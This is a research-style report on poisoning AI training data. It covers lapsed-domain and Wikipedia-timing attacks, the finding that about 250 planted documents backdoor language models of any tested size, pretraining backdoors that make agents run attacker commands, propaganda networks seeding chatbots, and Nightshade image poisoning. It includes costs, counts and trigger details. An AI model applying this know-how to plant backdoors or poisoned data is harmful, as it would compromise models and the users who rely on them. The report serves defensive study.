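A publisher faces much less uncertainty when a dataset consists of a public list of web addresses. The maintainers of many image datasets publish captions and addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. If the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, someone else can buy the name and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

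*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates what it would cost to poison datasets by buying lapsed domains. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.05 percent of LAION-400M and 0.6 percent of FaceScrub, an older collection of faces with more lapsed domains. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had already lapsed.

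The researchers bought a few such domains and counted visitors without serving any altered images. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

To measure the effect, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M (0.00025 percent of the total) and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in the intended way 60 percent of the time, and made a safety filter flag a harmless image over 90 percent of the time.

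Each planted image replaces a genuine one, so additive contamination doesn't cover this attacker. The attacker can also read the full list before choosing which domains to buy. The attack is therefore a restricted form of nasty noise, in which the attacker can replace only images on domains that are for sale and can't change the captions.

Wikipedia had a similar weakness. Developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next snapshot. But the snapshot process went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to land just before an article was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records that such edits could have reached the snapshot in 6.5 percent of English articles, if reversal by other editors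 were the only obstacle. Bans and limits on editing would have kept an attacker far below that. Of the 35 other language editions they studied, 22 were more vulnerable than the English one.

Six of the image datasets now publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the image changes at all. The most popular download tool can check these fingerprints and discard any image that fails. With this check, an attacker who buys a domain can still make genuine images disappear but can't substitute others. The check also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress their images for innocent reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. Three large datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no fingerprints.

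Carlini and colleagues proposed taking the Wikipedia snapshot in a random order, or holding it back until editors have had time to correct it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50 to 90 percent.

Fingerprints and delays don't help with an ordinary crawl of the web, because both need a trusted version of the page or a trusted editor, and a page that was poisoned from the start has neither.

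### The 250-document experiment

Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must supply a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents in random positions. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

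The planted documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was about as hard to guess as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

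At every model size, the trigger raised perplexity by over 200 with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. Charts from Anthropic, which took part in the study, show that 250 documents affected the smallest model least, with a rise of about 240 by the end of training, compared with over 400 for the larger ones. With 500 documents, the final rise was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

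The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The table gives their share of the training data at the standard ratio.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 100 documents (failed) | 250 documents (worked) | 500 documents (worked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% | 0.0070% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00042% | 0.0011% | 0.0021% |
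| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00012% | 0.00030% | 0.00060% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.000065% | 0.00016% | 0.00032% |

A corruption rate of 0.0014 percent was too low to affect the smallest model, while a rate almost nine times lower was enough to affect the largest. The rate therefore can't determine whether the attack works.

The researchers found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 percent. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also started from three points in Pythia's original training, the last of which came after four times as much clean data as the first. From each starting point, the model learned the behaviour from about the same amount of poisoned data.

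They then turned to fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of examples ranged from 1,000 to 100,000. The results roughly follow the formula

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b),

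where n is the number of training examples and b the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, an attacker who wants an 80 percent success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000, and about 34 out of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit their data about as well, so this one is not a safe guide to much larger datasets.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the developer trains the model. When researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 percent, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. But when they reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, by a factor of 16, the number needed rose from 20 to 90.

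### A guarantee that improves while the attack doesn't weaken

Under nasty noise, the best possible guarantee for simpler learners limits average error to twice the corruption rate. If a theorem set the same limit for language models, the limit with 250 planted documents would be 0.007 percent for the smallest model and about 0.0003 percent for the largest. The largest model's limit would be 22 times lower, yet the trigger works at least as well on that model.

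The theorem would still hold, because the trigger hardly affects the average error. But the falling limit isn't evidence that more clean data protects the model. If an attacker can plant only a fixed number of documents, the corruption rate falls as the dataset grows, so any guarantee that depends only on that rate improves even if the attack is no harder to carry out.

A simplified calculation shows how the number of planted documents could matter when their share of the training data does not. Suppose one weight controls how likely the model is to write gibberish after the trigger. Clean documents never contain the trigger, so they don't change this weight. Each planted document increases it slightly, by less each time as the probability of gibberish rises.

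Suppose the probability of gibberish starts at 0.7 percent (log-odds of −5), and each planted document raises the log-odds by 0.04 times the probability that the model still gives to normal text. The probability of gibberish is then 22 percent after 100 documents, 79 percent after 250, and 93 percent after 500. The starting point and step size are arbitrary, but the calculation doesn't depend on the amount of clean data.

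In pretraining, models usually go through the data once, in small batches. A larger dataset means more steps, so each planted document still affects the weights when its batch is processed. If a developer instead took a fixed number of steps, each based on an average over the whole dataset, doubling the clean data would halve the influence of the planted documents on every step. The attacker would then have to plant twice as many to compensate.

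In Manoj and Blum's backdoor theorem, the required number of poisoned examples is also independent of the amount of clean data. But neither the theorem nor the calculation above accounts for forgetting, which happens in real networks because clean documents change weights that the backdoor also uses. In the standard datasets, planted documents were about 48 million tokens apart for the smallest model and over a billion apart for the largest, so the largest model had much more time to forget each one. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards nearly eliminated the backdoor in Llama.

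Nobody has shown why the longer gaps didn't protect the larger models. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the extra clean data. Their main comparison can't test this explanation because model size and dataset size increased together. The runs on half and twice the usual data keep model size fixed, and in those runs the models learned the backdoor after about the same number of planted documents. But those runs cover only a fourfold range of data and only the two smaller models.

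They also offer an explanation based on the order of training. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, but they leave this for others to test.

Graf and colleagues provide a partial check from another research group. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included planted claims favouring one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna. They set the corruption rate in advance, but some pairs of models trained on similar amounts of planted text. A model with 65 million parameters trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, and its preference for the favoured company rose by 9.5 percentage points. A model with 709 million parameters trained on about 280,000 planted tokens, and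 its preference rose by 11.1 points, although it had trained on 11 times as much text overall.

Another pair of results fits less well, since a model with 150 million parameters shifted by 16 points after about 600,000 planted tokens, while the largest model shifted by only 11.2 after about 520,000. The amount of planted text seems to predict the effect better than its share of the training data does, but these few results can't show that only the amount matters. Unlike a secret trigger, these companies also appear in honest text, which may counteract the planted claims.

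### What survives later training

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on example conversations and preference pairs before releasing it, and this can remove what a publisher planted. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survives realistic training of this kind, but they tried to remove the German one by training the model on German questions with English answers. This cut its success rate to nearly zero in Pythia, and 50 to 100 such examples were enough to weaken it greatly in GPT-3.5-turbo. But a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor would not know which examples to use.

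*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) studied an attacker who could poison much more text, 0.1 percent of the pretraining data. According to Souly and colleagues, its backdoor for producing gibberish survived both fine-tuning and DPO in models with up to 7 billion parameters, but most backdoors that made models obey harmful requests did not. This may be because safety training deals directly with harmful requests, whereas hardly any fine-tuning data discourages a model from writing gibberish after one particular phrase. The 2024 study trained all its models on the same amount of text, so it can't show whether the number or the share of planted documents determines the outcome.

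Planted preferences for a company mostly faded after fine-tuning. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, planted text at a rate of 0.1 percent raised the preference by 19 points after pretraining, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, so fine-tuning seemed to remove more of this kind of influence from larger models.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend for a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running computer commands. They planted documents meant to make the agent run a command that lets the attacker execute any program on the user's machine. These documents made up 0.1 percent of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, and all the later training was clean.

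The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted the attack as successful if the agent ran the attacker's command at least once. When the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request, the success rates were 13.1, 51.9 and 92.7 percent from the smallest model to the largest. On a single attempt, the largest model ran the command about half the time. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model's success rate over 32 attempts was only 10.5 percent. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

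The same paper limits how far the 250-document result applies. With 250 planted documents, the attack never succeeded at any of the three sizes. The comparison is a little unfair, because these documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained only 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the text in the earlier experiment. But 2,500 such documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that had been enough for gibberish, and the success rate was still only between 0 and 1.4 percent. An attacker who wants an agent to run a command after clean training evidently needs far more text than one who wants gibberish before that training.

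The same number of documents also had different effects at different model sizes. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 0.6 percent for the smallest model, 20.8 percent for the middle one and 0.8 percent for the largest. Hu and colleagues trained each of these models only once, and chance can change the result a lot. When they trained the largest model three times at the higher poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, its success rate ranged from 3.8 to 20 percent. These runs therefore neither confirm nor rule out that this behaviour takes a constant number of documents across model sizes. The two papers share two authors, so the later one is not an independent replication.

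Anthropic says it is unclear whether the original pattern holds for models larger than 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviours. It also argues that attackers' main difficulty was always getting text into the dataset, since someone who can guarantee that one page is included can make that page longer. The number of pages a publisher controls therefore only loosely limits how much text they can plant.

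### Defences that have to count documents

A filter that catches most planted documents might be enough if the attacker doesn't adjust. Removing three out of five would have reduced 250 documents to 100, which was too few to work. But an attacker who expects the filter can write 625 documents, and 250 will still get through. If the filter catches 99 percent, the attacker needs 25,000, which is more than most people with a few websites could plant.

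Several other defences are mainly proposals. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text of a page, trusting pages less if anyone can post on them, and comparing versions of a page over time to find suspicious additions. They have not tested how much planted text these steps would remove. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before it runs them, which could work even if the developer never discovers what was in the training data.

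A developer could also limit how much text any one website contributes. This would cap the budget of a publisher with a single site, however long its pages are, and the developer would not need to identify which pages are dishonest. The limit would barely constrain someone who can open hundreds of sites.

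## Propaganda networks that publish in bulk

The Pravda network has more than 150 websites, so a limit on how much text each site contributes would hardly constrain it. It writes nothing of its own. It copies articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, translates them automatically and posts them on sites aimed at particular countries, languages and politicians. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The EU imposed sanctions on the company and its founder in 2025. According to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), the network now translates articles into more than eighty languages. (DFRLab is the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.)

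The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the US nonprofit American Sunlight Project. Its researchers counted what ten of the network's 97 distinct sites published in 48 hours and scaled up the result. A single Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample. The sample also left out the site aimed at the United States, which alone published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, so the true total may be much higher. Output also changes over time. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found the German site had published over 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day. In June 2026, the site averaged only 100 a day.

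### Evidence that the network targets AI

The American Sunlight Project infers the network's purpose mainly from how badly it serves human readers. The sites have no search function, scrolling often fails, and some translations are poor. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, and half of the network's Telegram channels had eight followers or fewer. The researchers conclude that the most likely audience is automated, but they also consider that the operators may want to saturate the internet, or to make claims more believable by having people see them in several places.

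Other Russian propagandists have said they want to influence AI. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow, told a conference there that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". RBC-Ukraine's *Russia creates fake Wikipedia-style sites to influence AI and users* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on leaked documents attributed to the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under sanctions. The documents describe about 200,000 web pages for a German project and a plan to train six AI platforms on them, but they concern a different company from TigerWeb.

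A network's motive hardly affects which formal model fits it, because pages written to flood search results can end up in the same web crawls as pages written to corrupt training data.

### Training and retrieval

A false article can affect a chatbot's answer in two ways. A developer can train the chatbot's model on the article, which changes the model's weights. The chatbot can also find the article in a web search and base its answer on it, which leaves the weights unchanged. This is called retrieval, and the developer can stop it by blocking the site from the chatbot's searches. Only training on the article corrupts the training data, so the formal models in this report's first section apply only to that case.

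News reports often don't distinguish between retrieval and training. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, says that the network infiltrates chatbots' "retrieved data", but the same article also attributes the effect to saturated training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions only training data in its headline. One of NewsGuard's examples almost certainly involves retrieval. A chatbot repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump, and cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its audit two weeks later, which is too soon for the article to have been in the training data of a chatbot already in use.

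### Why the audits disagree

For that audit, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request meant to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34 percent repeated the claim, 48 percent refuted it and 18 percent did neither. In 56 answers, the chatbot linked to Pravda articles that spread false claims.

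*LLMs grooming or data voids*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, reported a much lower figure. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times from each of two cities, and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported a false claim. Eight percent, or 34 answers, linked to Pravda sites, and only four of those used the link to support a falsehood.

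The prompts explain part of the gap. A third of NewsGuard's 450 answers came from requests for misinformation, and 151 of the 450 repeated a claim. NewsGuard's article doesn't specify how many of the 151 came from those requests, so the rate for people who ask in good faith may be well below 34 percent. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a caveat, while the later study counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

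Web search also matters, but its effects are mixed. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports on NewsGuard's broader audits of news topics. Between August 2024 and August 2025, as chatbots began to search the web for current events, the share of questions they declined fell from 31 percent to zero, and the share of answers with false claims rose from 18 to 35 percent. If the remaining answers were refutations, their share also rose, from 51 to 65 percent.

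Audits from 2026 vary just as widely, partly because they measure different things:

- Siskind (2026), in *AI-Amplified Narratives*, counted citations of state-aligned media in answers about international conflicts. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) gives the result as 57 percent of responses. A citation is a low bar, since a chatbot can cite an article in order to refute it.
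- NDR found that chatbots cited the Pravda network in only two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz.
- The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by another Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported the claims, 31 percent used them without mentioning their origin, and 52 percent refuted them.
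- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions about false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but some of the AI summaries above search results were less reliable. The narratives first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so the test probably says more about retrieval than about training.

In the Misinformation Review study, all 34 links to Pravda sites came from prompts about obscure claims. The researchers' own prompts about details found only in Pravda stories produced links in 20 of 160 answers, and prompts taken from NewsGuard did so in 14 of 160. Prompts about three widely debunked claims produced none in 96 answers. The researchers attribute this pattern to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. They see it as evidence against deliberate manipulation,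 which they would expect to affect all kinds of prompt.

That last inference doesn't seem to follow, because a deliberate campaign would produce the same pattern. A propagandist who can only add pages will succeed first where there are few other pages to outweigh. The low overall rate is still good evidence that ordinary users rarely encountered the network's claims in the chatbots tested.

### What has reached training data

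DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examines training data directly and finds that by November 2025, Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site, up from 37 a year earlier. The site helps crawlers by giving them a directory of its pages. Even if a single monthly crawl of about 2 billion pages contained all 40,000, they would make up only 0.002 percent of it.

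The lab claims that "LLM training data has already been compromised", but it could not test whether any model had learned Pravda's articles. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, whose training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its content. The researchers instead tested the model on an RT article from January 2023 about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. When they gave it the opening sentence, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

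By contrast, the researchers could not get the model to reproduce anything from "Reliable Russian News", a site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have learned from them without memorising the text. The articles of a Chinese operation called Glassbridge were missing from the archive because their pages load the text with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the researchers found only pages without the article text. But Glassbridge sites also carry paid press releases that load without the script, and the model reproduced one from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN almost word for word.

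Reciting an article is also different from asserting its claims when someone asks about them. Fine-tuning removed most of the planted preferences in Graf and colleagues' largest model, so DFRLab overstates the case when it says that only a full retrain can remove harmful text.

### A tiny share of the corpus, most of one topic

Like the publishers in the previous section, TigerWeb fits the model of additive contamination by an oblivious adversary, though it can tell from the public web which topics have little coverage. Unlike a backdoor attacker, it wants to change answers to ordinary questions, and honest text about the same topics may contradict its claims.

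The local corruption rate, meaning the corrupted share of the text about one question, is therefore what matters. If all the corruption falls on one topic, the local rate is the overall rate divided by the topic's share of the corpus, as in the earlier calculation for small groups. If a corpus of 2 billion pages contains 40,000 false ones, all on one topic, they are a majority of that topic's pages when it has fewer than 80,000 in total, including the false ones. If the network spreads its pages evenly over 1,000 topics, it has 40 on each, and they are a majority on any topic with fewer than 40 honest pages.

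A propaganda network can plant an unsupported claim with only a few pages. In February 2026, twenty Pravda sites reported that Volodymyr Zelenskyy had told the Belgian prime minister in a call that the situation at the front was catastrophic. They cited a local Belgian radio station that mostly covers entertainment. DFRLab found no evidence that the call took place, and no other Belgian or Ukrainian media reported it.

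Suppose a crawler collects the station's article, one page from each of the twenty sites, and later denials from five newspapers. Then 21 of the 26 pages, or 81 percent, are false, compared with one in six without the network. A learner that follows the majority gets this question wrong, and collecting more pages from the same sources doesn't help. The effect on average error is negligible, because hardly anyone asks about the call.

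Training rewards a language model for matching the proportions in its data, so a model that learned these pages perfectly would usually continue a sentence about the call with the false version. In practice, a model might not learn a story that appears on 21 pages among billions. It might also learn from other text that such sites are unreliable.

The local rate can also differ between languages. 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне* describes an audit by Policy Genome, which asked six models about seven Russian narratives in three languages. DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers were all at least partly correct, but two of its seven Russian answers (29 percent) supported Russian propaganda. The sample is small, and the audit can't show whether training data caused the difference.

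### Deduplication and source weighting

Developers often remove duplicate text before training, but this can leave translations of the same story in place. The American Sunlight Project found that the network repeats the same text, often verbatim, at many addresses. Those copies should be easy to filter, while the story about the call appeared in eleven languages. If the developer removes exact copies and one version survives in each language, twelve false pages remain, including the station's article.

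Removing duplicates can also remove honest text. Newspapers often reprint news agency reports, and if all five denials are the same agency text, only one survives. The table shows the share of the remaining text that is false, assuming that the station's wording differs from the network's and all the denials are in one language.

| What the developer does | Five separately written denials | One denial printed in five newspapers |
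|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% | 81% |
| Removes exact copies | 71% | 92% |
| Also merges translations | 29% | 67% |
| Keeps every page but gives the network's a tenth of the normal weight | 38% | 38% |
| Removes the network's sites | 17% | 17% |

Merging translations restores an honest majority only when journalists have written their denials independently. A propagandist can also have an AI reword each copy so the copies no longer match. Reducing the network's weight works in both columns, here at any weight below a fifth. But the developer has to know which sites belong to the network. NewsGuard points out that new domains keep appearing, and that blocking them still leaves the Russian outlets the network copies from.

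False claims can also reach training data through sources that developers trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. If an editor copies a false claim from one of these sites into a Wikipedia article, the claim gets the weight that developers give Wikipedia.

If nobody publishes a denial, no weighting can help, because all the text about the call is false. Removing the network's pages would still leave the radio station's article. The Misinformation Review study proposes that search companies work with news organisations to fill such gaps in advance. The new articles would also help with training if they passed the developer's filters.

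## Artists and site owners who poison their own work

Artists who poison training data object to AI companies using their pictures without permission, and they corrupt only pictures they made themselves. Unlike propaganda networks, they usually have no claim to spread. The two best-known tools for this, Glaze and Nightshade, come from Ben Zhao's laboratory at the University of Chicago. Both change an image in ways that people hardly notice but that affect what an image generator learns from it. Some website owners do the same with text and code by giving crawlers corrupted pages that human visitors never see.

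### Hiding a style and corrupting a concept

Glaze is a defence against people who copy a particular artist. A copyist can take a freely available image generator, fine-tune it on 10 or 20 of the artist's works, and produce new pictures in the same style. *Glaze* (2023) describes how an artist can add a "cloak" of small changes to each work before posting it, so that a generator fine-tuned on the cloaked works learns a different style. University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* gives the example of Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who draws realistic figures. A generator trained on her cloaked work produced an abstract swirl that looked a little like a Van Gogh. Glaze works only if the copyist trains mostly on cloaked images, and it affects only the copyist's own version of the generator.

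Artists who use Nightshade (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) are trying to damage the generator itself, so that it draws the wrong thing for everyone. A generator learns from captioned images, and it first converts each image into features, which are numbers that summarise what the image shows. Nightshade slightly changes the pixels of a dog picture so that its features resemble those of a cat. The picture still looks like a dog and is still captioned "dog", so someone checking the pair by eye would find nothing wrong. A generator that trains on enough of these pairs draws cats when people ask for dogs.

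### The Nightshade experiments

Shan and colleagues argued that poisoning an image generator takes fewer than the millions of images most people assumed in 2023 because training sets were so large. They said the total size matters less than the number of images of each thing. In LAION-Aesthetic, which has 600 million captioned images, more than 92 percent of the nouns they checked each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04 percent of the total. Someone who wants to corrupt "dragon" has to compete only with pictures of dragons and related subjects.

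They tested four image generators, all since replaced by newer ones. They trained a small one from scratch on a million captioned images, and updated three existing ones, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, with 100,000 new images. They began with plain mislabeling, such as cat pictures with captions about dogs. According to an automatic classifier, 500 mislabeled images made the small generator draw the wrong thing 77 percent of the time, and 1,000 raised this to 92 percent. For the larger generators, it took about 750 to reach 85 percent.

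Nightshade needed far fewer poisoned images. On all four generators, 50 images gave a success rate of 70 to 80 percent, and 200 gave more than 84 percent. When the researchers made the images with one generator and used them against another, 200 still succeeded 72 to 90 percent of the time, so an artist doesn't have to know which generator will train on the work. Poisoning "dog" also spoiled "puppy" and "husky", so users can't avoid the problem by rewording their requests. After the researchers poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 images and trained it further on 200,000 clean ones, the attack still worked 84 percent of the time.

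In the small generator, the number of poisoned images needed grew in proportion to the number of honest images of the same subject and related ones, and came to about 2 percent of them. The subjects had 2,260 such images on average, so 45 poisoned images would usually have been enough. By contrast, 250 planted documents were enough for language models of every size tested. Unlike a secret trigger, a subject such as dogs appears in many honest pictures, and each of them weakens the attack.

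The larger generators seem to break the 2 percent rule. They had already learned each subject from an average of 986,000 images, 2 percent of which is nearly 20,000, yet 200 poisoned images worked. The likely reason is that the poisoned images competed mainly with the 100,000 new images in the update. If those had the same mix of subjects as the original 600 million or so, only about 160 of them concerned a typical subject, so 100 poisoned images would be a large share of the new images for that subject. The famous figure of 100 images therefore applies to a developer who updates a finished generator with a fairly small batch of new pictures. A developer who trains from scratch with a million clean images per subject might be safe from anything short of 20,000 poisoned ones, if the 2 percent rule extends that far.

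Zhao also describes "model implosion", in which a generator becomes useless for every request once people have poisoned enough subjects. Shan and colleagues observed this in Stable Diffusion XL. With 250 subjects poisoned, its overall image quality fell below that of a generator from 2017, and with 500 its output was close to random noise. They used 100 poisoned images per subject, so at 250 subjects the update contained 25,000 poisoned images and 100,000 clean ones, a corruption rate of one fifth. At 500 subjects, the rate was one third. In the small generator, which trained on more clean images, similar damage took 500 subjects, or about 5 percent of the data. Ruining a whole generator therefore takes a much higher corruption rate than spoiling one subject.

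### Downloads are not training images

Nightshade came out on 18 January 2024, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. According to Artnet News (2024), the team did not record where the downloads came from, but comments on social media suggested they came from all over the world. VentureBeat reported 2.2 million downloads of Glaze around that time, and University of Chicago Magazine later reported almost seven million.

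None of these figures counts poisoned training images. Some people download a program and never run it, or download it again for every update. An artist who uses it may post the results where no crawler looks, and a developer may discard them. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 465 mentions of Nightshade and 446 of Glaze in posts about taking action against AI. When they examined whole discussions of nine such tools, only 57 contained a claim that someone had used one. Many artists never post on Reddit, so we can't infer from this how many use the tools, but people evidently express enthusiasm for them much more often than they report using them.

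The stated motives are mostly defensive. Shan and colleagues point out that artists can join opt-out lists or publish instructions for crawlers to stay away, but companies can ignore both, and artists can't reliably find out if they do. VentureBeat reports that the team wants to make licensing pictures from their creators a viable alternative to taking them. Zhao says most of the artists he talks to fear finding their name attached to a generator that imitates them.

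The three existing generators in the experiments were finished before Nightshade came out, so their original training data can't include images from the public version. Any generator whose developer has collected pictures from the web since January 2024 might have trained on some of those images. Developers seldom publish the images they use, so outsiders usually can't check. Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI knew about Nightshade before the paper appeared, which gave them time to look for ways to filter out its images.

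Nobody seems to have documented a case in which Nightshade damaged an image generator in public use. This is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because a developer who noticed a bad update could restore the previous version and would have little reason to announce why. Still, after more than two years, the evidence that Nightshade works comes from laboratory experiments in which every poisoned image was certain to reach the training set.

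### Many users, one tool

Each artist controls only their own pictures, knows little about the developer's data and doesn't plan with the others. This fits Huber's version of additive contamination well, in which the corrupted examples come from a second distribution fixed in advance. The poisoning tool largely determines that distribution, and the corruption rate η is the share of images that artists have run through the tool. The choice to poison isn't quite random, since a fantasy illustrator is more likely to use Nightshade than a company that photographs furniture. The rate can therefore be much higher for fantasy art than for sofas, so developers should estimate it separately for each subject.

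When thousands of unconnected people use the same poisoning tool, their effects add up instead of tending to cancel as independent mistakes would. Suppose 100 artists each push a generator's representation of "dog" by one unit. If they push in unrelated directions, the total is typically about 10 units, the square root of 100. If a shared tool makes them all push the same way, the total is 100. With five equally popular tools that work in unrelated ways, the 20 users of each tool push in the same direction, and the total is typically about 45. The designers of a popular tool therefore act as a single oblivious adversary, whose budget is the number of images that other people choose to process.

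Shan and colleagues built Nightshade around this effect. Unpoisoned pictures of dogs differ in breed, background, lighting and caption, so their influences on training partly cancel, while Nightshade images that all resemble the same kind of cat reinforce one another. This helps explain how poisoning 2 percent of the images of a subject can change what a generator draws. A learner that reproduced the proportions in its data would draw a cat only about one time in fifty. The majority calculation that worked for the false story about Zelenskyy's telephone call greatly underestimates the effect of poisoning here.

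Besides using the same software, the users have to agree on what their poisoned pictures imitate. In the main experiments, every poisoned dog picture imitated the same other subject. If one artist's dogs imitate cats and another's imitate boats, both push the generator away from dogs, but towards different things. Shan and colleagues suggest that companies could coordinate on shared subjects, such as mermaids. Karan and Vincent (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, studied groups who change their own data to influence an algorithm, and found that in some cases poor coordination reduced the success rate from 100 percent to just under 60. It is not known how well thousands of artists would do without a plan.

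Sharing a tool also makes artists' poisoned images easier to detect. A developer can download Nightshade, process any number of pictures and train a detector on the results, which would be impossible if every artist used a private method. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that one detector found 93.8 percent of Nightshade images, 50 percent of Glaze images and all the images treated with both tools. An artist who uses both tools for extra protection may therefore make the picture easier to detect.

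### Detecting and removing the changes

Shan and colleagues tested several general-purpose filters in 2023. One removed images that the generator found unusually hard to learn, and another removed images that didn't seem to match their captions. Each caught only 47 percent of the poisoned images and flagged 10 percent of the clean ones. They also tried replacing the captions with machine-written ones, but the captioning software usually still recognised the dog, so the attack's success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points.

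*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) exploits the trace that poisoned images share. It learns from publicly available examples what the changes look like, then detects and removes them in other images. According to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student, LightShed detected Nightshade images with 99.98 percent accuracy and restored them for use in training.

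If LightShed is equally accurate on altered and unaltered images, and works as well on the open web as in the laboratory, it would miss one poisoned image in 5,000. Artists would need to post 500,000 poisoned images for 100 to get through. A developer who discarded every flagged image from a set of a billion would lose about 200,000 clean ones. The filters from 2023 would have discarded 100 million clean images from the same set and missed half of the poisoned ones. A new version of Nightshade with a different pattern could restore some of the artists' advantage until someone trained a detector on it.

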